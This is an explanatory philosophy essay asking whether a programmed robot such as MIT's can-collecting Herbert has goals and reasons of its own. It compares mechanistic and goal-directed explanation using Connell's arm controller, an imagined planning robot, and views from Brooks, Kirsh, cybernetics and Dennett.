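# Does a programmed robot have reasons of its own, or only its designers' reasons?

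## What is the question about a robot's own reasons?

People often act for reasons, as when someone takes an umbrella because it is raining. Philosophers of action ask what acting for a reason involves, and some ask whether a programmed robot could do it too, or whether the only reasons behind its behavior belong to the people who built it. The question arises even for simple robots. In the late 1980s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a mobile robot called Herbert to roam their laboratory, pick up soda cans and carry them back to a home location. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes the arm that picked up the cans.

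Suppose Herbert has just closed its hand round a can on somebody's desk, and a visitor asks why it did that. One engineer replies that something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Another replies that Herbert was collecting cans. A third replies that the people who built it wanted a tidy office. (The tidy office is an invention for the sake of the example. Connell's paper is about controlling an arm, not about litter.)

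All three replies can be true at once. The dispute about robots starts with the second, because it mentions a goal without specifying whose goal it is.

### Mechanisms and goals

The reply about the beam begins a mechanistic explanation, which explains a system's behaviour by its parts and how they act on one another. Many philosophers of science now accept the minimal definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. In Herbert's hand, the parts include the beam, a small processor and the finger motor. A routine Connell called GRAB monitors the beam and directs the hand to close for as long as something blocks the beam.

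According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an explanation of this kind can look backwards or inwards. The engineer looks backwards when she describes what led up to the grip, which is that the arm moved forward until the can passed between the fingers. She looks inwards when she describes how the hand is able to grip things. Neither account needs the idea of a can, except as a thing that blocks light. Connell acknowledges that the hand closes on whatever comes between the fingers, and he mentions the case in which it has grabbed a person's hand and the person tries to shake it loose.

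"Herbert was collecting cans" is a goal-directed explanation, which explains behaviour by the outcome it aims at. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) takes the basic form of such claims to be "the goal of x is y", where x is a piece of behaviour or a process and y is an endpoint. Here x is the closing of the hand and the driving and lifting that go with it, and y is cans at the home location.

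Closing the hand leads to a can at the home location, which leads to a clearer desk, which perhaps leads to happier staff. It is not obvious which of these effects to pick as the endpoint. Okasha thinks that, for similar chains in biology, singling out one effect as the function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of goals.

The goal of a behaviour can also differ from the benefit that explains why the behaviour exists. Okasha uses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day, and experiments with artificial lamps show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. Collecting cans is likewise different from having a tidy office. In a gallery where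 the cans were the exhibit, Herbert would collect them just as it does in the laboratory, but doing so would make the gallery worse.

A goal-directed explanation can be useful even if nothing inside the system corresponds to the goal. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto processes that merely look purposeful. He argues that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if goal-directed processes have something in common in their internal mechanisms, and that the most promising candidate is an internal representation of the goal.

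### Representation, intentionality and intention

A representation, in the sense used here, is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and is used by the system to guide its behavior. Suppose a can-collecting robot keeps a map and marks the desk where its camera last detected a can. Someone throws the can away, and the robot drives to the desk and closes its hand on nothing. The mark is a representation because it stood for a can on that desk, could be wrong (and was), and guided the robot's movement. A comment in the source code reading "this robot collects cans" doesn't qualify, because it has no effect on the running program.

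This definition does not require awareness. Okasha points out, in discussing animals, that cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to parts of an organism, and that conscious representation is only a special case. He also describes one way a representation of a goal can produce behaviour. The system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with the actual state of things, and changes the actual state to match.

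The planning collector, an imagined robot similar to Herbert, works like that. It stores the goal "can in bin", compares it with what its camera shows, and computes steps that would get the can into the bin. (While the can is still on the desk, the goal is unmet rather than false, so it "can be wrong" only in the slightly looser sense that it can fail to match the world.) Herbert stores no such goal. The historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a passage in which Rodney Brooks, whose control architecture Herbert used, rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allowed partial models of the world.

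Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The mark on the map has it because the mark is about a can on a particular desk. The word is misleading, because intentionality has no special connection with intending. The mark has no intentions, and neither does a shopping list, though both are about something.

An intention is a commitment to bring about an outcome, as opposed to merely causing or foreseeing it. If Herbert's motors disturb somebody on the telephone, Herbert only causes the noise. Suppose instead that the planning collector's software forecasts the noise of each route and selects the noisy one because it is shortest. The planning collector then at most foresees the noise. If it has an intention at all, the intention is to get the can into the bin, since that is the outcome for which it would compute a second route if the first were blocked.

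### Reasons why and reasons for which

The word "reason" is ambiguous, which can make the question look easier than it is. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, illustrates the ambiguity with a lecture he misses because he oversleeps. His oversleeping is a reason why he missed the lecture, but it isn't a reason for which he missed it, since he didn't consider the fact that he had overslept and decide to stay away because of it. If he keeps oversleeping and sees his doctor about it, then his oversleeping is a consideration on which he acts.

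A "reason why" is anything that explains why something happened, and a "reason for which" is a consideration in light of which an agent acts. Sandis assumes only that "reasons for which" are at most some of the "reasons why".

There are reasons why a machine does what it does, as there are for anything that has a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* record a very broad usage in which an explanatory reason is effectively anything that features in an explanation. In this sense, a loose wire is a reason why a lamp flickers, and the robot Herbert's program and the can between its fingers are reasons why its hand closed. Sandis calls the program a structuring cause, roughly what set Herbert up to respond as it does, and the can a triggering cause, what set off the response just then. Someone who doubts that robots have reasons of their own can accept all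 of this. Sandis asks instead whether robots can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do.

The difference exists even where nobody doubts that there is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. A fact about Othello explains the killing, which is that he believes she has betrayed him. A supposed fact about Desdemona motivates him, her betrayal, which never happened. Nothing actually favours the killing, so the encyclopedia separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from both motivating and explanatory reasons.

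The same distinction applies to the robot that drove to the empty desk. The engineer who debugs it will say that its map contained a false entry, and that is a good reason why it went there. But if the robot acted for a reason, the reason was presumably that there was a can on the desk, which is about the desk and not the map. We could therefore use a complete log of the robot's internal states to explain every movement and still not know whether it acted for a reason.

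The question also matters outside philosophy. Suppose a program classifies a woman called Lucie as high risk. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) says she is entitled to a justification for this, and asks whether the explanations people want from AI systems should be modelled on explanatory reasons in humans or on motivating ones. Sandis holds that if machines are to take important decisions for people, it is important that they take them for reasons.

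Acting for a reason may demand less than the example of the doctor suggests. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, considers people who see that the last bus is about to leave and start running, but miss it by a wide margin. They may have felt only dismay, with no view on whether they were running to reach the door in time or to get the driver to see them and wait. Yet there could be particular reasons why they ran, without which they would have stayed put. Butterfill concludes that there are two kinds of purposive action, one done without awareness of reasons and one done because the agent is aware of them. He reserves the phrase "done for reasons" for the second kind.

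Butterfill also describes a disagreement about what makes a consideration someone's reason. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, but she also appreciates being given any flowers, and philosophers disagree about how to determine which of these facts was his reason. For those Butterfill calls Mentalists, the answer depends on Ashwin's state of mind. If he acted on the belief that she likes lilies, that was his reason. For those he calls Teleologists, it depends on the function of whatever produced the action. On their view, her liking lilies is Ashwin's reason if buying lilies achieves his purpose in the normal way only if she likes them.

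A robot might more easily count as having its own reasons on the Teleologists' view. Nothing in Herbert is obviously a belief, but its grip has a condition for normal success, namely that the thing between its fingers is a can. However, the Teleologist's argument about Ashwin starts from a purpose Ashwin already has, and whether Herbert has a purpose is the point in dispute.

Goals therefore need attention before reasons do, although the two are different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the terms, a goal isn't itself a motivating reason. If the gardener's goal is to grow vegetables, her reason for planting today might be that the soil is warm enough. But on desire-based views, a fact favours an action only in relation to something the agent desires. In the Encyclopedia's example, Ronnie wants to dance, and the fact that there will be dancing at the party is a reason for him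 to go because it helps explain why going would get him what he wants. Other philosophers tie reasons to what is valuable instead. If the desire-based views are even roughly right, the fact that there is a can on the desk can favour an action by Herbert only if collecting cans is, in some sense, Herbert's own goal.

### What "its own goal" can mean

People who argue about whether a robot has its own goal may have any of three claims in mind.

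The least demanding requirement is that the robot contain a representation of the goal. The planning collector has one, but Herbert does not. We can check by examining the code and wiring to see what the robot's internal states represent and how it uses them.

To call the goal the robot's own in a stronger sense is to claim that what the representation stands for helps explain what the robot does. The entry "can in bin" is also a pattern of voltages in a memory chip, and those voltages drive the motors. Somebody could accept that the planning collector uses the entry at every step and still hold that the entry's meaning explains none of the robot's movements, because the same voltages would have produced the same movements whatever they stood for.

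The third claim is that the robot has the goal on its own account and not as someone's instrument. This is usually the claim sceptics mean to deny. According to *Machine Intentions*, they reason that an artifact's purpose and function come entirely from its design specification, so whatever a Mars rover does merely extends the roboticist's agency. They don't think the same is true of people.

A robot could easily contain a representation of a goal without having that goal on its own account. Suppose the planning collector has a dial that the office manager sets each morning to "can in bin", "cup in sink" or "chair under desk". The machine stores a representation of the selected goal, compares it with what the camera shows and works out a plan. But when the manager turns the dial from cans to cups, nothing in the machine keeps it working towards putting cans in the bin. The goal it pursues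 depends entirely on what she wants done that day, so it is as clearly an instrument as a kitchen timer is.

The same distinction applies to machines more complex than the one in the example. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses an android that chooses, decides and makes judgments. Wolf, the philosopher who imagined it, still holds that resentment and the other attitudes people take towards responsible agents would be out of place, because the android chooses as it does "only because he is programmed to so choose". Her conclusion is open to dispute, but her description of the android is not contradictory, and that is enough to show that having a goal inside and having a goal of one's own are separate claims.

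Something may also have a goal of its own without representing it. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr counted a bacterium's movement towards oxygen as goal-directed. It is doubtful that a bacterium represents oxygen-rich water in the sense defined above, but if it has a goal, that goal doesn't come from a designer or from anyone using the bacterium.

The three claims need different tests, and the order matters. The first question is whether the goal can be found inside the robot. If it can, the second is what the goal's meaning explains that the wiring does not, and the third is whether a goal that somebody else put there can be the robot's own.

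## Where is the goal in a robot built to collect cans?

*HERBERT* (Brooks, Connell and Ning, 1988) describes the robot as a low-cost mobile base with an arm, a laser range scanner and a set of slow 8-bit processors. The finished machine ran over 40 control routines on 24 processors, and Connell's 1989 report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, gives the robot's "only goal" as collecting and returning empty soda cans. That goal does not appear in any of the routines. The arm is the clearest example, because Connell's 1988 memo explains what triggers each routine that controls it.

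### Control by suppression

A conventional robot of the period turned its sensor readings into a model of its surroundings, passed the model to a planner and then carried out the plan. Brooks's subsumption architecture instead runs many short paths side by side from sensors to motors, each handling one task, such as keeping away from walls. Connell built the arm controller from 15 of these paths and ran them on eight processors. He calls them "behaviors", but we call them "routines" here to avoid confusion with the robot's behaviour, which we want to explain.

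Two routines can send the same motor conflicting commands. For instance, EXTEND drives the hand forward and STOP holds it still. Their wires meet at a junction, which Connell calls a suppressor node. While STOP is sending a signal, the junction passes it on and blocks EXTEND's. When STOP's signal ends, EXTEND controls the motor again. Connell fixed the routines' ranking when he wired the junctions, and it never changes while the robot is running. So the arm always carries out the command of the highest-ranking routine that is sending one. The controller never compares conflicting commands to work out which is more likely to get a can.

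In the original version of the architecture, a routine sent a single message that held the junction for a fixed time. If the arm finished its movement early, a lower-ranking routine might send its message while the junction was still closed to it. The message was lost, and the routine never repeated it. Connell fixed this bug by replacing the single messages with continuous signals, so a routine keeps control only while it keeps sending.

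Some routines have a timer that keeps them active briefly after their trigger has gone. EXTEND has one, so the hand keeps moving forward for a moment after its sensors lose an object. Apart from these timers, the arm controller has almost no memory.

### One retrieval, step by step

Herbert's hand always points straight down and moves within a vertical area of 18 by 40 inches that includes the floor and a tabletop. Besides the infrared beam between the fingers, the hand has contact switches on the fingertips and two more infrared sensors at its front edge. The beams from these two sensors cross about two inches ahead, so the controller can detect whether something is in front of the hand and whether it is at the crossing point.

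Suppose Herbert has parked beside a table with a can on it. Once the base has stood still for a while, the arm can move. ENGARDE raises the hand from its travelling position to near the top of the area, moves it out to the inner edge, and then shuts down. If the front sensors register nothing, no other routine is sending a command, so the default routine, DESCEND, drives the hand straight down until the fingertips hit the table. The fingertip switches set off BOUNCE, which sends the hand back up, and SURFACE, which moves it forward and slightly down. Usually the fingertips then touch the table again, and the hand hops along the surface until a can is in front of it.

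At that point the front sensors trigger two more routines. EXTEND moves the hand forward if either sensor has recently detected something, and OVER moves it straight up if something is at the crossing point. Together they raise the hand slightly above the top of the can and then move it forward, so that the can passes between the fingers and breaks the beam there. GRAB closes the hand. STOP freezes the arm for a moment, because the fingers close slowly and the arm could otherwise carry them past the can.

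HOIST and HOME both start when the arm is motionless anywhere other than its parking place. HOIST acts first, lifting the can almost to the top of the area and bringing it straight back to the inner edge. HOIST then stops, and HOME takes the hand the rest of the way to the parking place. Another routine blocks all commands to the wheels while the arm is out, so Herbert can't drive off until the arm is back. To put the can down, the robot lowers it until it presses against a surface with enough force to trip a switch in the wrist. The switch triggers DEPOSIT, which opens the hand.

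No part of the controller stores this sequence, and GRAB sends no message to HOIST. When the beam breaks, STOP halts the arm, and the halted arm triggers HOIST. Connell calls this communicating "through the world". If someone held a can between the fingers while the hand was still descending to the table, the hand would close and the arm would take the can home without any hopping or climbing, because the conditions that start the second half of the sequence would already be met.

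The history of HOME makes it even harder to find the goal in the routines. Connell originally designed HOME to abandon a reach by bringing the arm back when it stopped moving, either because it had reached the limit of its range or because it was stuck. He then noticed that the arm also stops when it has just gripped something, so HOME would bring the can back too, without any change. Because HOME responds the same way in both cases, an engineer who watched only its signals could not tell whether Herbert had a can.

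Connell considered a more explicit design, in which a signal on an internal wire would mean that the arm should retract. Every routine that could trigger retraction would connect to one end of the wire, and every routine that could carry it out would connect to the other. He rejected this because anyone adding a routine would have to know where the wire was. In the design he chose, three routines stop the arm and two respond when it stops, and a new routine can be added to either group without rewiring the others.

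Connell also left out any central description of cans, tables or the room. A robot with a full internal model would have to measure the can's height in the model. Herbert measures it by raising its hand until the front sensors no longer detect the can. The controller does need some facts about where the hand is, but he counts only seven, each a yes or a no. Four mark out the parking place, and the other three mark the edges of the hand's working area.

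### Variation and failure

Connell reports that the arm can collect cans from a variety of surfaces. Its routines also allow for cans at different distances, since the hand keeps hopping forward until it meets one. Connell (1989) also reports that the whole robot works in an unmodified office with people moving about.

This tolerance matters because reaching the same outcome from different starting points is one reason people attribute a goal. If the arm worked only when the can stood on one exact spot, we could just as well say that it repeats a fixed movement. Herbert's arm tolerates some variation without storing the outcome.

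Judging from the routines in the memo, the robot would not need a special plan if the can were on top of a book or behind a low barrier. A book is just a higher surface for the fingertips to bounce off. At a barrier, the front sensors trigger OVER and the hand rises. If the hand gets across and the sensors then register nothing, DESCEND lowers it on the other side. While the hand is rising, the controller has no information that there is a can behind the barrier, though an observer might describe the hand as reaching over the barrier to get the can.

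The arm controller can't plan a detour, and because it remembers almost nothing, it can get stuck in endless loops. For example, suppose a can stands just beyond the line at which another routine, EDGE, stops the hand. The hand stops there, and HOIST and HOME bring it back empty. Nothing records the failure, so if the robot's vision system still places the can within reach, the base stays parked, which is the condition for the arm to come out again.

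Herbert's failure to adjust counts against it. A person could make the same mistake once or twice, but Herbert's thousandth attempt would go exactly like its first, because nothing in its controller detects that it keeps failing to get a can.

### Plans at "compile time"

Connell says that representations and plans are present only at "compile time". In programming, this is when a compiler translates a program into machine instructions, before the program runs. He means that representations and plans went into building the robot, but the robot doesn't use them while it runs.

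EDGE, for example, stops the hand at a line, though the hand can often reach further. Connell set the limit there because beyond it the hand can no longer rise straight to the top of the area, which HOIST needs it to do. He planned EDGE so that the hand would not go anywhere HOIST could not bring it back from. Yet EDGE contains no reference to HOIST, and it would still stop the hand at the same line if somebody removed HOIST from the robot.

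The routines for hopping along a table are similar. Connell says they contain an "operational representation" of the fact that objects often rest on surfaces, which is a looser use of "representation" than the one defined earlier. If all the cans in a room hung from strings, Herbert's hand would hop along an empty table. Connell's assumption would be wrong about that room, but no state inside Herbert would be, because none of its states stands for the claim that objects rest on surfaces.

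Herbert may still contain some representations. While EXTEND's timer is running, its state plausibly represents an object ahead of the hand. This state guides the arm, and it can be wrong if someone has just taken the object away. HOME comes even closer to having a goal, because it uses stored facts about where the parking place is and moves the hand until it gets there. So Herbert may well represent where its hand should be, but it has no comparable representation of where cans should be, which was the goal in question.

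### The planning collector

The planning collector, the imagined robot that stores "can in bin", gets the same result by a different method. It also stores a list of facts, such as "can on desk" and "hand empty", and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. It works backwards from the goal. Releasing the can over the bin would achieve the goal, but requires the robot to be at the bin and holding the can. Closing its hand round the can would let it hold the can, but requires it to be at the desk with its hand empty. Driving to the desk would get it there. When every remaining condition is already on the list of facts, the robot has a plan, and it carries out the steps in forward order.

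On an ordinary day an onlooker might not be able to tell the two robots apart. The differences appear when something changes.

Suppose somebody swaps the can for a coffee cup just as the arm comes out. If the cup fits between Herbert's fingers, the hand closes on it and the arm brings it back, since GRAB responds to anything that breaks the beam. The planning collector may avoid this mistake if it checks its camera before gripping, because "can on desk" is no longer true and putting a cup in the bin doesn't achieve its goal. But if it makes the whole plan at the start and carries it out without looking, it will throw the cup away. Storing a goal prevents the mistake only if the robot keeps comparing the goal with what is in front of it.

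Suppose somebody leaves a large crate in the only doorway Herbert has been using. Herbert's proximity sensors may keep it from hitting the crate, and if there is a gap it may work its way through, but it will not compute a route through the kitchen. The planning collector can delete the doorway from its map and plan a new route from where it is, as long as the map shows the kitchen door. But the map may be out of date. If the kitchen door is locked and the map doesn't show that, the planning collector will head for it anyway, an error Herbert can't make because it has no map.

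The difference is clearest when an engineer tries to change what the robot collects. In the planning collector, she can change the stored goal from "can in bin" to "cup in sink" and leave everything else alone. The robot then drives to different places, picks up different things and recovers from obstacles in ways that get cups to the sink. Herbert has no such entry. To make it collect only cups, she would have to alter how it locates objects and add something to the hand that distinguishes cups from cans.

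This is more than a matter of convenience, because the parts of the planning collector's entry can be recombined. If the planner can handle "can in bin" and "cup in sink", it can also handle "cup in bin", even if nobody thought of that combination when they built it. An engineer could build a Herbert with two complete sets of routines, one for cans and one for cups, and a switch to select between them. Flipping the switch would redirect the whole robot, much like rewriting the goal, but it would offer only the two options that somebody had built. The planner uses the entry's content to work out behaviour that no one had worked out before, so it is much more natural to say that the entry represents the goal than that the switch does.

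### Three ways of getting to a goal

The ethologist David McFarland, writing with Bösser in *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993), distinguishes goal-achieving, goal-seeking and goal-directed systems, and these distinctions fit the two robots well. A goal-achieving system recognises the goal, or at least changes its state, when it arrives there, but how it arrives depends largely on its surroundings. A goal-seeking system tends towards a certain end without explicitly representing it. Their example is a marble in a bowl, which always comes to rest at the same place. A goal-directed system contains an explicit representation of the goal, which guides its behaviour.

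The planning collector is goal-directed. Its stored goal determines which steps it computes and, if it checks as it goes, when it abandons them. (McFarland himself was sceptical about how far science needs goals of this kind.)

Herbert is harder to classify. While the hand is hopping along a table, it fits the description of a goal-achieving system. Nothing draws it towards a can, so it meets one only if one happens to be in its path. The can then breaks the beam, which changes what the robot does next. Once the front sensors have detected the can, the arm looks more like a goal-seeking system, because EXTEND and OVER correct its position from a range of starting points, much as the sides of the bowl bring the marble back to the bottom. Perhaps the categories apply better to stretches of behaviour than to whole machines. HOME, taken alone, might even count as goal-directed with respect to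 the position of the hand.

Herbert's can collecting, though, is not goal-directed in McFarland's sense. Connell's phrase "only goal" still fairly describes what the robot achieves and what he built it to achieve.

### Brooks and Kirsh on doing without representations

Brooks did not regard the missing representation as a defect, because he thought most intelligent behaviour works without one. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to him in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). Kirsh reconstructs Brooks's case before criticising it, and frames the challenge as whether 97% of human activity gets by without concepts.

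In Kirsh's reconstruction, the case starts from what particular tasks require. A robot that has to get through doors doesn't need to know the full shape of a door. It may only need to detect a top right corner and a bottom left corner in a suitable arrangement, as long as nothing else in its building has corners arranged that way. Most of the information a robot needs is also available in the world, so the robot can look again instead of keeping a record. General-purpose models take a lot of computing and break easily. Brooks also accused AI researchers of inventing tidy models of the world, assuming the senses would somehow deliver them, and then solving planning problems that exist only inside the models.

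Kirsh describes the approach as replacing representation with control. If a designer arranges for the right routine to take over at the right moment, the robot will behave as if it were choosing between goals, although it never predicts the results of its choices. Herbert's arm works this way. Kirsh thinks the approach is well worth pursuing and grants that a surprising amount of behaviour may need nothing more.

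Part of the disagreement is about the word "representation." Signals in Brooks's robots vary with features of the surroundings, such as edges and movements of the hand. Kirsh points out that if a signal represents whatever it varies with, Brooks's robots are full of representations. On Kirsh's reading, Brooks rejects specifically symbolic representation, whose elements a system can combine and manipulate. "Can in bin" is symbolic in this sense, unlike the signal from Herbert's finger beam.

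The definition used in the comparison so far falls between these two, because it requires that a representation can be wrong. This definition is hard to apply to the finger beam. When a visitor's wrist breaks the beam, the signal is wrong if it stands for a can and right if it stands for something between the fingers. Connell built the robot to collect cans, which favours the first reading, but the routine responds the same way to wrists and cans, which favours the second.

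Kirsh's main argument is that control can replace representation only where the situation contains enough perceptible clues to settle what to do, and where a wrong move does no lasting damage. In his example of a jigsaw puzzle, a player can test whether a piece fits a gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so there is no need to look ahead. But a host making tea for guests needs information that can't be found by looking at the kettle. The host has to know how many people are coming before filling it, and has to arrange the tray with later items and the walk to the parlour in mind.

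Herbert's task is more like the jigsaw than the tea. Cans stand still, and a failed grip usually wastes only time. The endless loops occur where the task stops resembling the jigsaw, because the robot needs information about the past to break the loop and hasn't kept it. Kirsh makes a similar point about retracing a path. A robot that has passed an object and turned round faces the back of it, which won't match a stored picture of the front. To recognise the place, the robot needs a record that doesn't depend on where it was standing.

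Kirsh is less convincing on another point. He argues that a robot that can pick up a Coke can should be able to pick up a coffee cup, but that a routine tuned to a streak of red and a shiny circular surface will not transfer. Representations would help, he says, because they let a system treat two objects as alike even when they differ in nearly every surface detail. Kirsh finished revising the paper in January 1988, five months before the date on Connell's memo, and the hand Connell describes is not tuned to red or to shininess. It closes on whatever passes between its fingers, so it can also pick up a cup of the right size. But because it ignores the differences between objects, it can't leave the cup alone when someone is still using it. The example therefore supports Kirsh in a way he didn't intend, since a robot that should pick up some graspable objects and leave others needs some way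 to tell them apart.

Brooks could reply that another sensor and another routine would fix this, and for cups they probably would. Kirsh considers what happens as such fixes accumulate. He imagines a household robot choosing a midnight snack. Under fixed-priority control, hunger always takes priority over thirst until hunger drops below some level, so the robot can look in the refrigerator and choose based on what it finds. But people also care about taste, diet, comfort and appearance, and how much each one counts depends on the others. Kirsh thinks that a system with many such desires has to weigh them, and that it can't do so unless it represents them separately.

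Recovering from failure raises the same difficulty. Someone mending a radio reasons about what could be causing the fault when the usual repairs don't work, because the same symptom can call for different repairs. A robot with no model of the radio would need a ready-made response for every possible fault. Kirsh accepts that a designer might supply all these responses, but says the designer would have used concepts to work them out and "compiled his answer to hide the systematicity".

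Connell had said much the same about Herbert, using the same metaphor, but he did not mean it as a criticism. He and Kirsh agree that a designer can do the conceptual work in advance and leave the robot with only the results. Connell did this with 15 routines for one arm and one kind of can, but Kirsh doubts that a designer could do it for a household robot with many desires and many things that could go wrong.

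## What does a goal explain that the mechanism does not?

Connell's memo explains the movements of Herbert's arm without mentioning a goal. An engineer who knows the memo well may still say that the arm rose to get over the can, and it isn't obvious what this adds. Perhaps she is only describing a particular kind of mechanism, an idea proposed more than forty years before Herbert was built.

### Purpose as feedback

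In the 1940s many scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to need causes that come after their effects. If a torpedo hits a ship at noon, the hit can't have made the torpedo turn a minute earlier. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to keep purpose without the backward causes. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

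"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sets aside an object's internal structure and considers only how the object changes its surroundings and how outside events change it. The paper counts behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. It admits that this definition is vague and makes it more precise with negative feedback, in which the gap between the object and its goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that drifts to the left of its target steers right and stops correcting as the gap closes, and everything that steers it happens before it hits.

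On this account, a machine can have a purpose separate from its designer's. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but Rosenblueth and colleagues did not count the clock's running as purposeful because its hands don't move towards any final condition. They also didn't count a gun's firing, since somebody can fire a gun at random. They did call the target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". By the same standard, Herbert's hand becomes purposeful once its sensors have detected a can.

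Feedback can also explain some failures. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to a machine that overshoots its target, corrects too strongly and overshoots further the other way. The patient has the same goal as anyone else lifting a glass to drink, so the goal alone can't explain the swinging.

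The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions were too broad. He noted that a still object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it, and that the essay he was criticizing did not define "correlation." He took the word to mean that two things stand in some relation to each other. On that reading, a firework that burns out and lands on a roof has reached a final condition correlated with the roof.

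Negative feedback doesn't obviously solve the problem. Taylor restated it as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. Suppose a gas burner heats a pan of milk until the milk boils over and puts out the flame. The flame's effect has opposed it, but nobody would say the burner was trying to go out. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that feedback counts only when it reduces an error relative to a specific goal, and that the burner has no goal. But then we need some other way to identify which things have goals, which is what feedback was supposed to provide.

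### Patterns at the higher level

Another philosopher, Charles Taylor, defended goal-directed explanation in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Denis Noble, a physiologist, criticised Taylor's defence in 1967 and later described their exchange in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022). Noble thought the defence required that two pieces of behaviour could differ without any difference in the nervous system, which he found hard to accept as a physiologist.

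Taylor replied that there need not be a gap. Suppose scientists match each behaviour in a series, B1, B2, B3, with a neural event, E1, E2, E3. Even if the match is perfect, the neural events might look like a jumble, and only the behaviours might show a pattern that explains anything.

Suppose an office buys ten can-collecting robots from ten manufacturers, each with different chips and software. Every time somebody moves a can, all ten robots change course towards it. An engineer can trace each change of course through that robot's circuits without finding any gaps. But the ten circuit states may have nothing in common except that each one turned a robot towards a can, so she would miss what the ten events share if she described only the circuits.

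Noble answered, and still thinks, that if there is no physical gap, whether goal-directed explanations are valid is a conceptual question, not an empirical one. He seems to be right that no experiment on the circuits could settle it, since he and Taylor would expect the same results. But whether the higher-level pattern exists is at least partly an empirical question, because someone could use it to predict what the ten robots will do tomorrow and be wrong.

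### The Oxford debate

In the 1980s Noble and the philosopher Alan Montefiore held seminars on these questions at Balliol College, Oxford, with McFarland and the philosopher Kathy Wilkes. Montefiore and Noble published the resulting debate in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989). Noble recalls that he and Montefiore were mostly on one side and Wilkes and McFarland on the other, so the debate did not divide the scientists from the philosophers.

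McFarland questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs goals or intentions. As Noble understood him, intentions are feelings, and they need not influence how we behave. Herbert is a good example for such a sceptic, because Connell's routines, together with the position of the table and the can, determine what the arm does. Adding "in order to collect cans" to the account doesn't add another cause. An ethologist might reasonably worry that a phrase like this makes people stop looking for the routines.

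Montefiore thought that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without the concepts of goal and intention, so we need them to understand human beings. This seems a strong reply to somebody who wants to drop goals everywhere, because that person presumably intends to be understood. It is a much weaker reply to McFarland, whose proposal was about the science of animal behaviour. It also gives us no reason to attribute a goal to Herbert, which doesn't use language.

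Noble argued that our intentions are responsible for our actions, but that they do not cause events in the nervous system in the way that a nerve impulse causes a muscle to contract. He also held that describing an intentional action as the working of a machine leaves out the most significant facts about it.

Wilkes agreed with the last point and explained it by arguing that what counts as significant depends on what puzzles the person asking. "Being a cause", "serving to explain" and "being responsible for" don't mean the same thing, and an explanation may fit one of these descriptions but not the others. She found it increasingly hard to think of a real case in which an explanation by intentions and one without them were rivals, because they hardly ever explained exactly the same thing.

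Noble's article contains a case that fits her view, though he uses it for a different purpose. Squid have a giant nerve fibre, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to work out how a nerve impulse travels. The zoologist J. Z. Young, who had discovered the fibre, joked that giving Hodgkin and Huxley the Nobel Prize was a bit like giving a prize to the typewriter and not to the author. Their equations explain how the impulse travels along the fibre. Young wanted to know why the squid has such a large fibre, and the answer, which is compatible with their explanation, is that it helps the animal escape from predators.

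We can sort many explanations of Herbert in the same way. If a visitor asks why the hand closed when it did, the answer is that the can had just broken the beam. If she asks why anyone would put a beam between the fingers, the answer has to mention cans. But the two kinds of explanation can conflict when people use them to make predictions. Someone who thinks Herbert is trying to collect cans may expect it to find a way round a blocked doorway, while someone who has read the list of routines will not, and only one of them can be right.

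### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the test. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the properties of the system's materials. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as its designer intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them.

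In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics gives us directly. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "if it's too cold, start heating" and the intentional description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a program that plays a board game well, the intentional stance is far easier. A mechanical description of the Go program AlphaGo would consist largely of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a good deal about its play.

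Dennett holds that if a pattern lets us predict a system reliably, the pattern is really there, and the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense he thinks we need. He therefore doesn't think we are merely pretending when we attribute them to it. On this view, a goal adds a pattern that we could miss even if we knew every detail of the mechanism. This is close to Charles Taylor's reply to Noble.

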